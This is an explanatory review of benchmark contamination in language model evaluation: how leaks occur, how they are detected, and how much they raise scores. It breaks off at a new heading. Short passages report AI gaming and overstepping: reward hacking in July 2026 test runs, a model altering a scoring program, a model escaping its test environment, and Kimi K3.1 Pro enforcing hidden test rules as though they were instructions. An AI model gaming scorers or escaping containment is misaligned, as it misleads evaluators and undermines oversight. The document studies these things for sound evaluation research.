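# Benchmark leakage in language model evaluation, and evaluation protocols that keep the answers hidden

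## What benchmark leakage is and how it happens

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The correct answers are called the answer key or, in many papers, the ground truth. Benchmark leakage, or contamination, occurs when test items or their answers reach a model before or during the test, so that the score reflects the model's access to them rather than its ability.

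A benchmark score alone does not show whether a model worked out the answers or had seen them in training. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by thinking and the other by having seen the answer key. With language models, the difference is even harder to detect because most companies do not publish the text they train on.

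### One question and its answer key

*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a benchmark of 5,957 multiple-choice questions in elementary science. In one test question, the test-taker must pick the animal that a red-tailed hawk searching for prey will most likely attack. The options are (A) an eagle, (B) a cow, (C) a gecko and (D) a deer, and the answer key lists C. A correct answer earns one point, so random guessing on the 500 test questions yields about 25%. Mihaylov and colleagues estimate that people score close to 92%.

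Crowd workers wrote these questions from a "book" of 1,326 science facts. Each worker received one fact, thought of a piece of common knowledge to combine with it, and turned the combination into a question with three wrong options. The worker then had to check that two simple programs, one based on text search and one on word association, got it wrong. The question was kept only if at least four of five other people answered it correctly. The fact behind the hawk question was presumably that hawks eat lizards, and the common knowledge that a gecko is a lizard. The benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can combine the two, but a model can skip that step if its training text mentions the hawk and the gecko in one sentence.

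### From publication to training text

Mihaylov and colleagues put the dataset online, and other researchers tried to beat the best score on it. One group wrote a paper about a method that turned each question and option into a statement. The paper used the hawk question as its worked example, so it contained a sentence in which the hawk swoops down on a gecko. The group posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv, and the compilers of the Pile, a large public text collection for training language models, included papers from arXiv. Although nobody involved was trying to cheat, anyone who then trained a model on the Pile trained it on the hawk question and its answer.

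Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index over 46 terabytes of internet text and searched it for the test questions of 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in the collection. They found 10.8% of OpenBookQA's test questions to be dirty in the Pile, and 30.2% in a web crawl from early 2025. (A crawl from a few weeks earlier gave 14.6%, so single crawls vary a lot.) Across all the benchmarks, 72.5% of the dirty questions in the Pile appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 18.1% appeared with no answer. A language model sorted the questions into these categories, so the shares are approximate. The search finds only exact text, so it can miss questions that have been lightly reworded.

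Benchmark questions can also leak through sources other than research papers. Xu and colleagues found a question from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, in a blog post that quoted it as an example. They found questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, in a second dataset, whose makers had copied the questions and put mistakes into the solutions to test whether models would notice. Some benchmarks use questions that were already on the public web, such as the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also name code repositories and discussion forums as sources. They point out that a benchmark behind an access gate can still enter training data indirectly, for instance when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one.

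Most of this concerns pre-training, the first training of a model on large text collections. Test items also turn up in the data for post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model behaves and solves tasks, which uses collections of questions, conversations and worked solutions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all the post-training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word. The developers had filtered their data for test items, and ZebraLogic was one of the benchmarks on which they reported results. They have since fixed the error. This doesn't show that Olmo is unusually bad, because the leak could be found only because the data was public.

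Word-for-word copies are easy to detect. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for "semantic duplicates", which are training items worded differently from a test item but similar enough that learning to solve them is enough to solve the test item. They found at least one for every test problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this with different variable names and a different method. The filters that developers commonly use look for matching strings, and together they removed 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates. Such duplicates can arise without anyone copying the benchmark, because programmers often write functions like this without having heard of MBPP.

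A model can memorize a leaked test well enough to reproduce it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Baidu. They gave it five solved OpenBookQA examples and one test question, about saving money for a vacation. They had switched off the usual stopping rule, so after answering, the model went on to write more questions from the test set, in their original order, with options and correct answers. Of the next 15 questions, 14 matched the originals completely, and none of them had been in the input. A high OpenBookQA score from such a model is very little evidence that it knows science or can reason.

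### Questions sent as prompts

A test can also leak when somebody uses it. Many of the strongest models run only on the computers of the model owner, the organisation that holds the model's weights (its trained parameters) and runs it for others. An evaluator, the person or body that runs the test, has to send the questions to the owner, who can keep them. If the owner later trains on stored conversations, the training data will include the test items, even if nobody published them. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues call this "indirect data leaking" in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024).

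Their survey covers the first year of ChatGPT, from late November 2022 to early October 2023. Of the 255 papers they collected, 212 were relevant and had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. OpenAI's terms at the time allowed it to train on text entered into the ChatGPT website. It did not train on data sent through its programming interface, although the terms allowed that too before March 2023. Ninety of the 212 papers had used the website. Together, they sent OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and more than half of those datasets were sent almost in full.

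That figure counts the samples exposed to OpenAI, and Balloccu and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI trained on any of them. Only about 5.6% of the samples came from parts marked as test or development data, and nearly all the rest came from datasets that the papers treated as a single whole. Where a paper did not give the number of samples and its authors did not reply, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that it had used the entire portion, which may make the count too high. The count also leaves out every experiment that nobody wrote up. The survey is now dated, since it reflects one company's terms in one year.

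Benchmarks can still leak this way, though. A logged prompt is harder to filter out than a web page, because the evaluator has often wrapped the question in instructions, shortened it or altered it on purpose. It may also be better training material, because the instructions explain how to do the task. Some evaluators in the survey also supplied the correct answers, as worked examples or so that ChatGPT could grade against them.

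Published chat logs can also contain test questions. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented post-training recipe, lists several public collections of real chatbot conversations that overlap with test sets. One of them, LMSys-Chat-1M, overlaps with 10.3% of the test questions that the Tulu team used from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Presumably people had pasted benchmark questions into chatbots to see how they would respond.

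### Five types of leakage

A remedy that works against one of these routes can be useless against another, so Angulo and colleagues sort leakage by which remedies work against it. They distinguish five types. In one, the information arrives during the test. In the other four, it arrives through training and concerns the item itself, the material behind the item, a later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern the item follows. The types are ordered so that the standard remedy for each type doesn't stop the next.

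**Direct** leakage occurs when a test item gets into the training text, as happened with the hawk question. Translations and partial paraphrases also count, because Angulo and colleagues classify leakage as direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. The remedies are to keep the benchmark private or to search the training text for test items and delete them.

**Derivative** leakage happens when a model has trained on the material a test was written from, so it can affect even a private test. One example is a clinical genetics benchmark based on published case reports. Even if the questions stay private, the reports are on the web, and a model trained on them can recall which gene goes with which patient. Benchmark writers can reduce the problem by tracking where their material comes from, or by writing items whose answer no single source contains.

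Prior access is not always contamination. OpenBookQA, for example, relies on public science facts that the test-taker is supposed to have. Training on the sentence that hawks eat lizards gives a model no unfair advantage on the hawk question, because the question tests whether the model can apply that fact. By contrast, a model trained on the case report has skipped what the genetics benchmark is meant to measure.

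Checking an item's sources doesn't prevent **temporal** leakage, where the answer becomes known after the question is written. Suppose an item presents the evidence available in some past year, and the model must predict which gene causes a disease. Geneticists later find the gene. A model whose training data runs past the discovery can recall the answer, even though every source behind the item is older and nobody copied the item. Forecasting tests are clearly vulnerable to this. Evaluators can avoid it by using questions that were still open when the training data ended, but they have to trust the developer's stated cut-off date.

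Questions written after the training cut-off can still be affected by **distributional** leakage, in which no item has leaked but the training data contains so many problems with the same structure that the model can follow the template. Angulo and colleagues cite models that do well on newly written word problems but fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They recommend fixing a set of such harmless changes before scoring, then reporting the score with and without them. They treat a gap larger than chance as evidence of distributional leakage, but not proof.

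A training experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues gives the idea some support. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories, and accuracy rose just as much on the half they had left out. Accuracy on a separate detective-story test did not change, but the model started near chance there, so this is weak evidence. Training on text that merely resembled the MuSR questions made little difference, and training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped on that benchmark. Where the effect does hold, publishing half of a benchmark's questions can inflate scores on the half kept secret.

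Among the Olmo findings, the duplicated functions that flatten lists look distributional, because programmers would have published such functions even if MBPP had been kept private. The verbatim ZebraLogic puzzles are direct leakage.

**Acquired** leakage happens during the test, when a model that can open files, run programs or search the web comes across the answer while it works. Angulo and colleagues distinguish three levels:

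- The answer lies in the test environment itself, as when a coding task comes with a version history that includes the later fix.
- The model retrieves the answer from the open web.
- The model breaks out of the environment that was supposed to contain it. Here they rely on a single incident, from July 2026.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) ranks leakage at the web level by severity. The mildest form is a search result that reveals only the benchmark's name or its question numbers. A page containing the question's source passage is worse because it narrows the search considerably. The most severe form is a page that contains both the question and its answer, since the agent then only has to copy the answer.

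Cleaning the training data does not prevent leakage during an evaluation run. Writing new questions doesn't either, because a copy can appear online the same day. Evaluators have to remove answers from the environment, cut the network connection and read the record of what the model did. Even cutting the connection fails if the model breaks out of the environment. Because this leakage depends on the particular run, a benchmark's author cannot rule it out in advance, so Angulo and colleagues attach their disclosure form to the score rather than the benchmark.

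Angulo and colleagues draw their central claim from this ordering, which is that holding a test back prevents only the first type, direct leakage. This is partly true by definition, since direct leakage is whatever holding the test back would have prevented. The rest of the claim depends on whether the other four types occur and matter, and the evidence for that is uneven. Earlier researchers had documented temporal, distributional and acquired leakage under other names. For derivative leakage, Angulo and colleagues give an example but no measurement.

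The claim also slightly understates the value of secrecy. A web search cannot find an answer key that isn't on the web, so withholding the key reduces acquired leakage, though it doesn't eliminate it. However, a private test prevents direct leakage only while it stays isolated, and it is no longer isolated once an evaluator sends its questions to a hosted model.

The scheme is new and has had little testing. Two outside coders used it to record which types of leakage each of 41 published documents addressed. Their agreement on acquired leakage was poor, and they often disagreed about whether the category applied at all.

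### Benchmaxxing and tricking the scorer

A suspiciously high score can have causes other than leakage. Qin and colleagues use "benchleaking" only for test examples that enter the training data. They distinguish it from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer optimises toward a benchmark without the test examples entering training. The developer might generate many similar questions, tune the model to the expected answer format, or guess what the scorer rewards. For OpenBookQA, the developer could train the model on thousands of new four-option questions about what owls and foxes eat.

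The two are hard to tell apart from scores. Rewriting the questions lowers a benchmaxxed model's score, but it would also lower the score of a model that had memorised the originals. There is stronger evidence of leakage when a model produces test content that it could not have worked out from the input. Qin and colleagues report a possible case in Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a task that called for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. When they prompted the model to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the task's hidden tests check, although the instructions had mentioned none of them. The model could have guessed these ranges, because harmony textbooks give conventional ones, but its predecessor produced such unexplained rules on far fewer tasks.

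Benchmaxxing looks a lot like distributional leakage. Angulo and colleagues count an over-represented pattern as contamination, whatever caused it, while Qin and colleagues count only the test examples themselves. The narrower definition is better for deciding who may see an answer key, because benchmaxxing involves no leaked test items or answers. A developer who knows the style of the questions can do it even if the answer key stays secret.

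Angulo and colleagues distinguish acquired leakage from tricking the scorer. Acquired leakage changes the information the model has about the answer, while tricking the scorer changes how an answer already fixed is scored. A model that finds the letter C in a stray file has acquired the answer to the hawk question. A model that alters the scoring program so that every submission counts as correct has not acquired the answer, and even "cow" would be marked correct. The remedy for the stray file is better isolation, and the remedy for the altered program is a better scorer.

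In practice, people confuse leakage with reward hacking, a common name for gaming the scorer. Both occurred in the July 2026 runs, and OpenAI, which was running the test, classified web searches for benchmark solutions as reward hacking. Those searches were leakage by the criterion that Angulo and colleagues propose.

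## How much leakage raises scores

Finding a test question in a model's training data does not show how many points it added to the score. The model might have answered correctly anyway, or it might have learned nothing from a question that appeared once among trillions of words. Comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the test would measure the effect, but nobody trains such a second version of a commercial model. Researchers instead look for signs that a model was trained on a test, recalculate its score without the exposed questions, or deliberately add test questions to the training data of their own models.

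### Detecting leakage from outside

Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, so they have to test the model itself. One sign of leakage is that the model predicts the benchmark's text too well. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a whole text. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every token correctly with certainty, and 20 if it always splits its probability equally among 20 tokens that include the correct one.

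N-gram accuracy is a stricter measure of the same thing. The tester cuts the text off at several points, has the model generate the next few tokens, often five, and counts how often they match the original exactly. With the hawk question from OpenBookQA, the tester could cut the text after "an eagle" and "a cow" and check whether the model continues with "a gecko" and "a deer". A model that had never seen the question would be unlikely to produce those two animals.

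Low perplexity is weak evidence of leakage by itself, because some text is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. Solutions to school arithmetic, for example, are full of steps like "3 + 2 = 5". Testers therefore compare the model's perplexity on the test with its perplexity on reworded versions, or on similar questions written later. Even a clear difference shows only that the model has probably seen the text, and it might have got the answers right anyway.

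For multiple-choice tests, the tester can also shuffle the options and compare how probable the model finds each order. Four options have 24 possible orders, so the published order would come out most probable by chance on about one question in 24. A single such result therefore means little, but if it happens on half the test, the model has very likely seen the published file. The method can raise a false alarm when a benchmark lists its options in a natural order, such as numbers from small to large. It can also miss a leak if the training copy had the options in another order, and it needs the model's probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide.

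Researchers used these methods widely in 2024, on models that are now long out of date. Ruijie Xu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, applied perplexity and n-gram accuracy to 31 models on mathematics benchmarks. They found many signs of training on the benchmarks' training portions, which is usually allowed, and some signs of training on test questions. Shiwen Ni and colleagues shuffled answer options to rank dozens of open models, and found the strongest signs of leakage in the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned new problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models lost little. This comparison gives an amount in points, but benchmaxxing or slightly harder new problems can also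 cause a drop.

Few-shot continuation, the method that led ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base to write out OpenBookQA questions, gives stronger evidence. The tester lets the model keep writing after its answer and checks whether it produces other questions from the same test. Older tests gave the model the first half of a question and asked for the second, which the model might guess. In few-shot continuation, no part of the matching question is in the input, so a complete match is hard to explain unless the model trained on that question. Finding no matches shows much less, because a model can have trained on a test without writing it out on demand.

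Benchmark authors can design a benchmark to make leakage easier to detect, for instance by watermarking the questions or capping the accuracy a model can reach without having seen the answers.

### Four base models and 20 benchmarks

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, makes the most extensive recent use of few-shot continuation. Qin and colleagues tested four open base models from Chinese companies: ERNIE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. The 20 benchmarks covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and science.

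They count a test item as leaked only if the model writes, within one generated item, the complete question, all its options or its accompanying passage, and the correct answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. For HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises, the model has to reproduce the full task description and the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works equally well doesn't count. One HumanEval exercise contains the misspelling "examble", and both ERNIE and MiMo reproduced it.

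The table gives the share of each test set that leaked by this rule, for the eight benchmarks where the models differed most.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
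| MBPP (Python) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MBPP+ (Python) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

On eleven of the other twelve benchmarks, no model leaked more than 4% of the items, and HellaSwag, PIQA and MATH-500 had no matches. On the twelfth, WinoGrande, all four models appeared to leak 13 to 14%, but this is almost certainly an artefact. WinoGrande consists of twin sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one twin can generate the other even if it was never in the training data. Qin and colleagues say that these matches are not evidence of leakage, although they still count them in their averages.

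Of the four models, only MiMo and ERNIE had heavy leakage, which affected most of HumanEval in both and large parts of three other benchmarks in ERNIE. Four models are too few to show that the problem is getting worse across the industry, as the paper's title suggests, but they show that a base model released in 2026 can contain most of a test.

### Marking the leaked items wrong

Qin and colleagues then calculated an "Anti-Hack score" for each model by marking every leaked item wrong while still counting it in the total. ERNIE had solved all 164 HumanEval exercises, and in the continuation test it had written out 158 of them with their solutions. Marking those 158 wrong leaves 6 correct out of 164, which lowers its score from 100% to 3.66%.

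Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, the adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last.

| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

About half a point of each model's loss comes from WinoGrande, so DeepSeek and Hy3 each lost only about one point to matches that might be real leaks.

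The Anti-Hack score assumes that the model would have failed every leaked item, so ERNIE's 3.66% doesn't mean that it can solve only 4% of simple Python exercises. Hy3 solved 89% of HumanEval and leaked less than 7% of it, so a comparable model should be able to solve exercises like these. If the continuation test has found all the leaks, the Anti-Hack score is a lower bound on ability and the original score is an upper bound. For ERNIE on HumanEval, these bounds are 3.66% and 100%, so the leak has made the benchmark useless for judging how well ERNIE can program.

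If some of the items counted as clean were also in the training data, the model's true ability could in principle be lower than its Anti-Hack score, so the score is a reliable lower bound only if all the leaks were found. The score also depends heavily on the matching rule, as the results on HumanEval+ show. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 exercises as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but its official solutions are often different. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with that dataset's official solution. Its Anti-Hack score on HumanEval+ is 78.66% if a leak requires reproducing both the question and the solution, but 1.22% if reproducing the question is enough.

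The published figures also allow a less pessimistic estimate, based on comparing ERNIE's accuracy on the items it wrote out with its accuracy on the rest. On GPQA-Main, the graduate-level science test, ERNIE wrote out 155 of the 448 questions. It answered 118 of those correctly (76%), but only 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three base models scored about the same on the whole test, between 48% and 51%. By this estimate, the leak would have raised ERNIE's overall score by around 9 points, to 59%. On GSM8K, the gap in accuracy between the two groups of questions is about 6 points. On OpenBookQA it is less than 2 points, because ERNIE correctly answered 71 of the 73 questions it did not write out.

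If the written-out items were dropped instead of marked wrong, ERNIE's average would be about 84, and it would still lead the other three. The ranking therefore changes mostly because leaked items get zero credit. The estimate of 84 may still be too high, since a model that can write out 85% of a test in the published order has very probably trained on the rest as well. ERNIE's real ability must lie between the two figures. The study shows that ERNIE's first place is not trustworthy, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

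### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A model that has gone through post-training normally stops after its answer, so testers have to look for other traces of leakage. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, R40 Research, November 2026) describes one such trace in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Schaeffer and Räuker examined the model on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and hidden tests check the result. In 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the rule.

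Qin and colleagues repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways. First, they let each model solve 63 tasks normally, once each, and used an automatic judge to look for hidden rules that had not appeared in the instructions or the output of earlier commands. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced such a rule on 9 tasks (14.3%) and Kimi K3 on 1 (1.6%). Then they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it went on to list its instructions. With this opening, Kimi K3.1 Pro produced hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) and Kimi K3 on 6 (9.1%). The four vocal ranges in the Bach chorale task came from a run of the second kind.

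In one normal run, the task was about measuring radioactivity in food. The model considered a further correction, wrote that its instructions forbade it, and left it out, although its reasoning had raised a physical objection. The task contained no such prohibition. The model's figure fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

Like the vocal ranges, some of these rules could be good guesses. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, reports that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, kept referring to a "grader" in its reasoning, even on tasks that had none, and spent much of its effort trying to infer what the test's author intended. But guessing doesn't explain why the newer model still follows a rule after someone has edited the task to require the opposite. The edited tasks are the best evidence that the model remembers the tests, and the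 counts from an automatic judge are weaker evidence. Even the edited tasks don't show how the model learned the rules. The developer might have trained it on the text of the tests, or rewarded it for passing them, in which case it could have learned the rules without reading them.

The agent doesn't see these tests while it works, but that doesn't make them secret. Qin and colleagues, who are outsiders, could compare the model's statements with the hidden tests line by line, and they list the Terminal-Bench 4.0 dataset and its scoring software as hosted on Harbor Hub, an online registry of benchmarks. This does not establish that anyone could download the tests before Kimi K3.1 Pro was trained. But the findings are no argument against keeping answers properly secret, because people other than its author already had this answer key.

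Anyone can run Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a set of 113 programming tasks on the same registry, with a single command. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, hand-written programs that "the agent never sees" grade the results, but anyone who runs the benchmark on their own computer has to receive those programs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that Datacurve limited contamination by writing the tasks from scratch and never submitting the solutions to the software projects. That keeps the solutions out of the projects' public code, but it can't stop a model developer from training on the benchmark itself.

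Gavin Lo and Justin Lo built MaxxBench (October 2026) from 89 of these tasks. They made small changes to the requirements or the starting code, such as demanding lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the modified ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. A model that had learned the original tasks too well would show this pattern, but so would any model if the changes made the tasks harder. That second explanation is difficult to rule out without testing a model known not to have trained on the original tasks. MaxxBench is therefore much better evidence that scores on familiar tasks don't fully carry over to slightly different ones than it is of a leak.

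### How many copies it takes

Researchers can be sure what a leak did only if they cause it themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of language models from scratch. (This is Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford, not the Joachim Schaeffer of the Kimi report.) The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Their training text included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test portion of the MATH benchmark, which has 5,000 competition problems. The models had to write out a solution, which counted as correct if its final answer was mathematically equivalent to the official one.

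Including up to 10 copies of the test data in the training data made almost no difference to scores, but around 100 copies raised them to nearly the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of its training data.

The effect on prediction began much earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a standard scaling law, L = E + C₀ · C^(−α), where L is the model's average prediction error on the official solutions (the logarithm of perplexity), C is the amount of training computation, and C₀ and α are fitted constants. E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. E was 3.594 without a leak (a perplexity of about 36) and 0.0347 with 316 copies (about 1.04).

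Almost every model trained with even a single copy of the test got below 3.594. According to the law, one copy therefore improved prediction more than an infinite amount of training on clean text would. This conclusion assumes that the law holds far beyond the range of the experiment. The models trained with one copy still solved hardly any problems, so perplexity should be interpreted with caution, because it can reveal a leak that has had practically no effect on the score.

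When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the advantage disappeared, even for models trained on the test 316 times. They conclude that the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. But the clean models solved at most 0.04% of these problems. Models this small may have been unable to learn competition mathematics at all, so the result is weak evidence about whether a larger model would learn something general from leaked solutions.

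The memorised solutions were also fragile. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with 10 copies or fewer, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A single wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised text, and a longer solution has more tokens to get wrong. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and practically all of it on solutions of around 400. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which leaves far fewer chances for error, so the effect of a leak should be more robust in that format.

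Later training also changes the effect of a leak. Training contaminated models for longer on fresh text diluted the leak and made them worse at predicting the test solutions. Further training on MATH's official training problems helped models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test but hurt those trained on more, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised. These results are hard to extrapolate to commercial models. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests that they would need fewer, but in this experiment they also lost the advantage more readily with further training on clean text.

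Schaeffer and colleagues found that the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used test suite from the research group EleutherAI, had a bug that marked about 30% of MATH's official solutions as wrong. Until the developers fixed it in August 2025, a model that had memorised the whole answer key would have scored only about 70%.

### Leaks with answers that nobody can work out

Even in a controlled experiment, some questions are easier than others, and a model may solve a leaked question without using the leak. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removed both problems by using tasks whose answers can't be worked out by reasoning. In one kind of task, the model must write a Python function that keeps all records whose value is at least some threshold. The model is given an arbitrary code for the task and four possible thresholds (3, 5, 7 and 9). A private list matches each code to a threshold. A model that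 hasn't seen the list can only guess, and will be right 25% of the time.

Singh wrote 2,048 such task families, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. A program ran each task's four candidates and kept the task only if exactly one candidate passed every hidden check and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them. He then split each language's families in half and trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights attached to an existing model. He trained adapter A on the private answers for one half and adapter B on those for the other, repeating each answer 32 times in each of two formats. For every task, one adapter was trained on the answer and the other was not, so differences in task difficulty cannot distort the comparison. He did this with two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and collected a total of 589,824 answers.

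The table shows accuracy on the original tasks, followed by the percentage-point gain from exposure on three versions of them. The second version is reworded. The third has new names for the database's tables and columns, or for the fields of the Python records.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain, original | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
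| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

All twelve gains are statistically significant, but they are fairly small given that the models had seen each answer 64 times. If a model recalls some answers and guesses the rest, the largest gain corresponds to recalling about one answer in seven.

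The experiment shows that exposure alone can raise a score, but the sizes of the gains don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks. Singh ran the adapters at between 28% and 44% of a full-strength setting and used an unusually high temperature for Gemma on SQL. Different settings would presumably have given different gains. He trained only one adapter for each half, so the error margins don't include variation between training runs. He warns against treating the results as a general correction for contamination.

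A more basic difference is that a model can often work out the answer to an ordinary question. A leak can't raise its score on questions it would have got right anyway, which is probably why exposure seems to have helped ERNIE so little on OpenBookQA. But a model can also learn more from an ordinary leak than from a list of arbitrary pairs, because a worked solution may contain a method that helps with other questions. This may have happened when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded MuSR questions and it improved as much on the half it had not seen as on the half it had.

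Rewording the test removed the advantage from the planted leak in the MATH experiment but barely reduced it in LeakScale, probably because LeakScale's reworded tasks keep the arbitrary code. A model that has linked the code to the answer doesn't need to recognise anything else, and one of the two training formats taught only that link, without the rest of the task. The MATH models, by contrast, had to recognise a problem from its wording and then reproduce a long solution. Rewording probably has an intermediate effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, since their answers are short but a rewording can change every word that the model might recognise. A model that still scores well on a reworded test may therefore be able to do the task, or may remember enough of the leak to find the answer.

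## Public answers in shared test suites

Anyone can download most of the tests in these studies, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, together with their answers. Researchers often run them through a test suite, software that bundles many benchmarks, their answer keys and the code that runs and scores a model. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, for example, covers more than 60 benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks. Some researchers blame such suites for leakage.

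### How LM Evaluation Harness runs a test

A short configuration file describes each test. The LM Evaluation Harness documentation prints the one for ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. The file names the dataset and the portion to use, and then the columns that hold the question, the options and the correct answer. (The last column has the name "answerKey".) An evaluator starts the test with one command. The LM Evaluation Harness page *Concepts & Architecture* sets out what happens next, which comes down to four steps:

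1. The harness loads the data, usually from the Hub, a website where the company Hugging Face hosts models and datasets. Each row holds a question and its answer, so the key is on the evaluator's computer before the model has received a single question. Anybody else can download the same file without using the harness at all.
2. A template turns each row into a prompt. If the evaluator wants worked examples in the prompt, the harness adds solved questions with their answers. It can also store the finished prompts on disk for later runs.
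3. The model processes the prompts. On a multiple-choice test, the harness can measure how probable the model finds each option as a continuation. For the hawk question that would take four requests, ending in the eagle, the cow, the gecko and the deer. The right answer is among them, but nothing marks it as right. On other tests the model writes out an answer. If the model runs on its owner's computers, the owner receives every prompt.
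4. A filter extracts the answer from the model's output, and the scorer compares it with the key. The harness then averages the results.

Logs can also leak the answer key. The LM Evaluation Harness page *CLI Reference* lists separate settings for saving every input and output, uploading them to the Hub, and making the upload public. A log that pairs each output with its score reveals the answer to every question the model got right. The harness can also put such an upload behind an access gate. Lighteval, Hugging Face's own suite, saves these details by default, but according to Hugging Face's *Logging* page, it uploads nothing unless the user asks and keeps uploads private unless the user changes that setting.

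This matters little for ARC-Easy, because its answers are on the Hub anyway. It matters more when someone loads a private dataset, which the harness allows, because one careless setting can publish the whole test.

### The case for leaving the answers public

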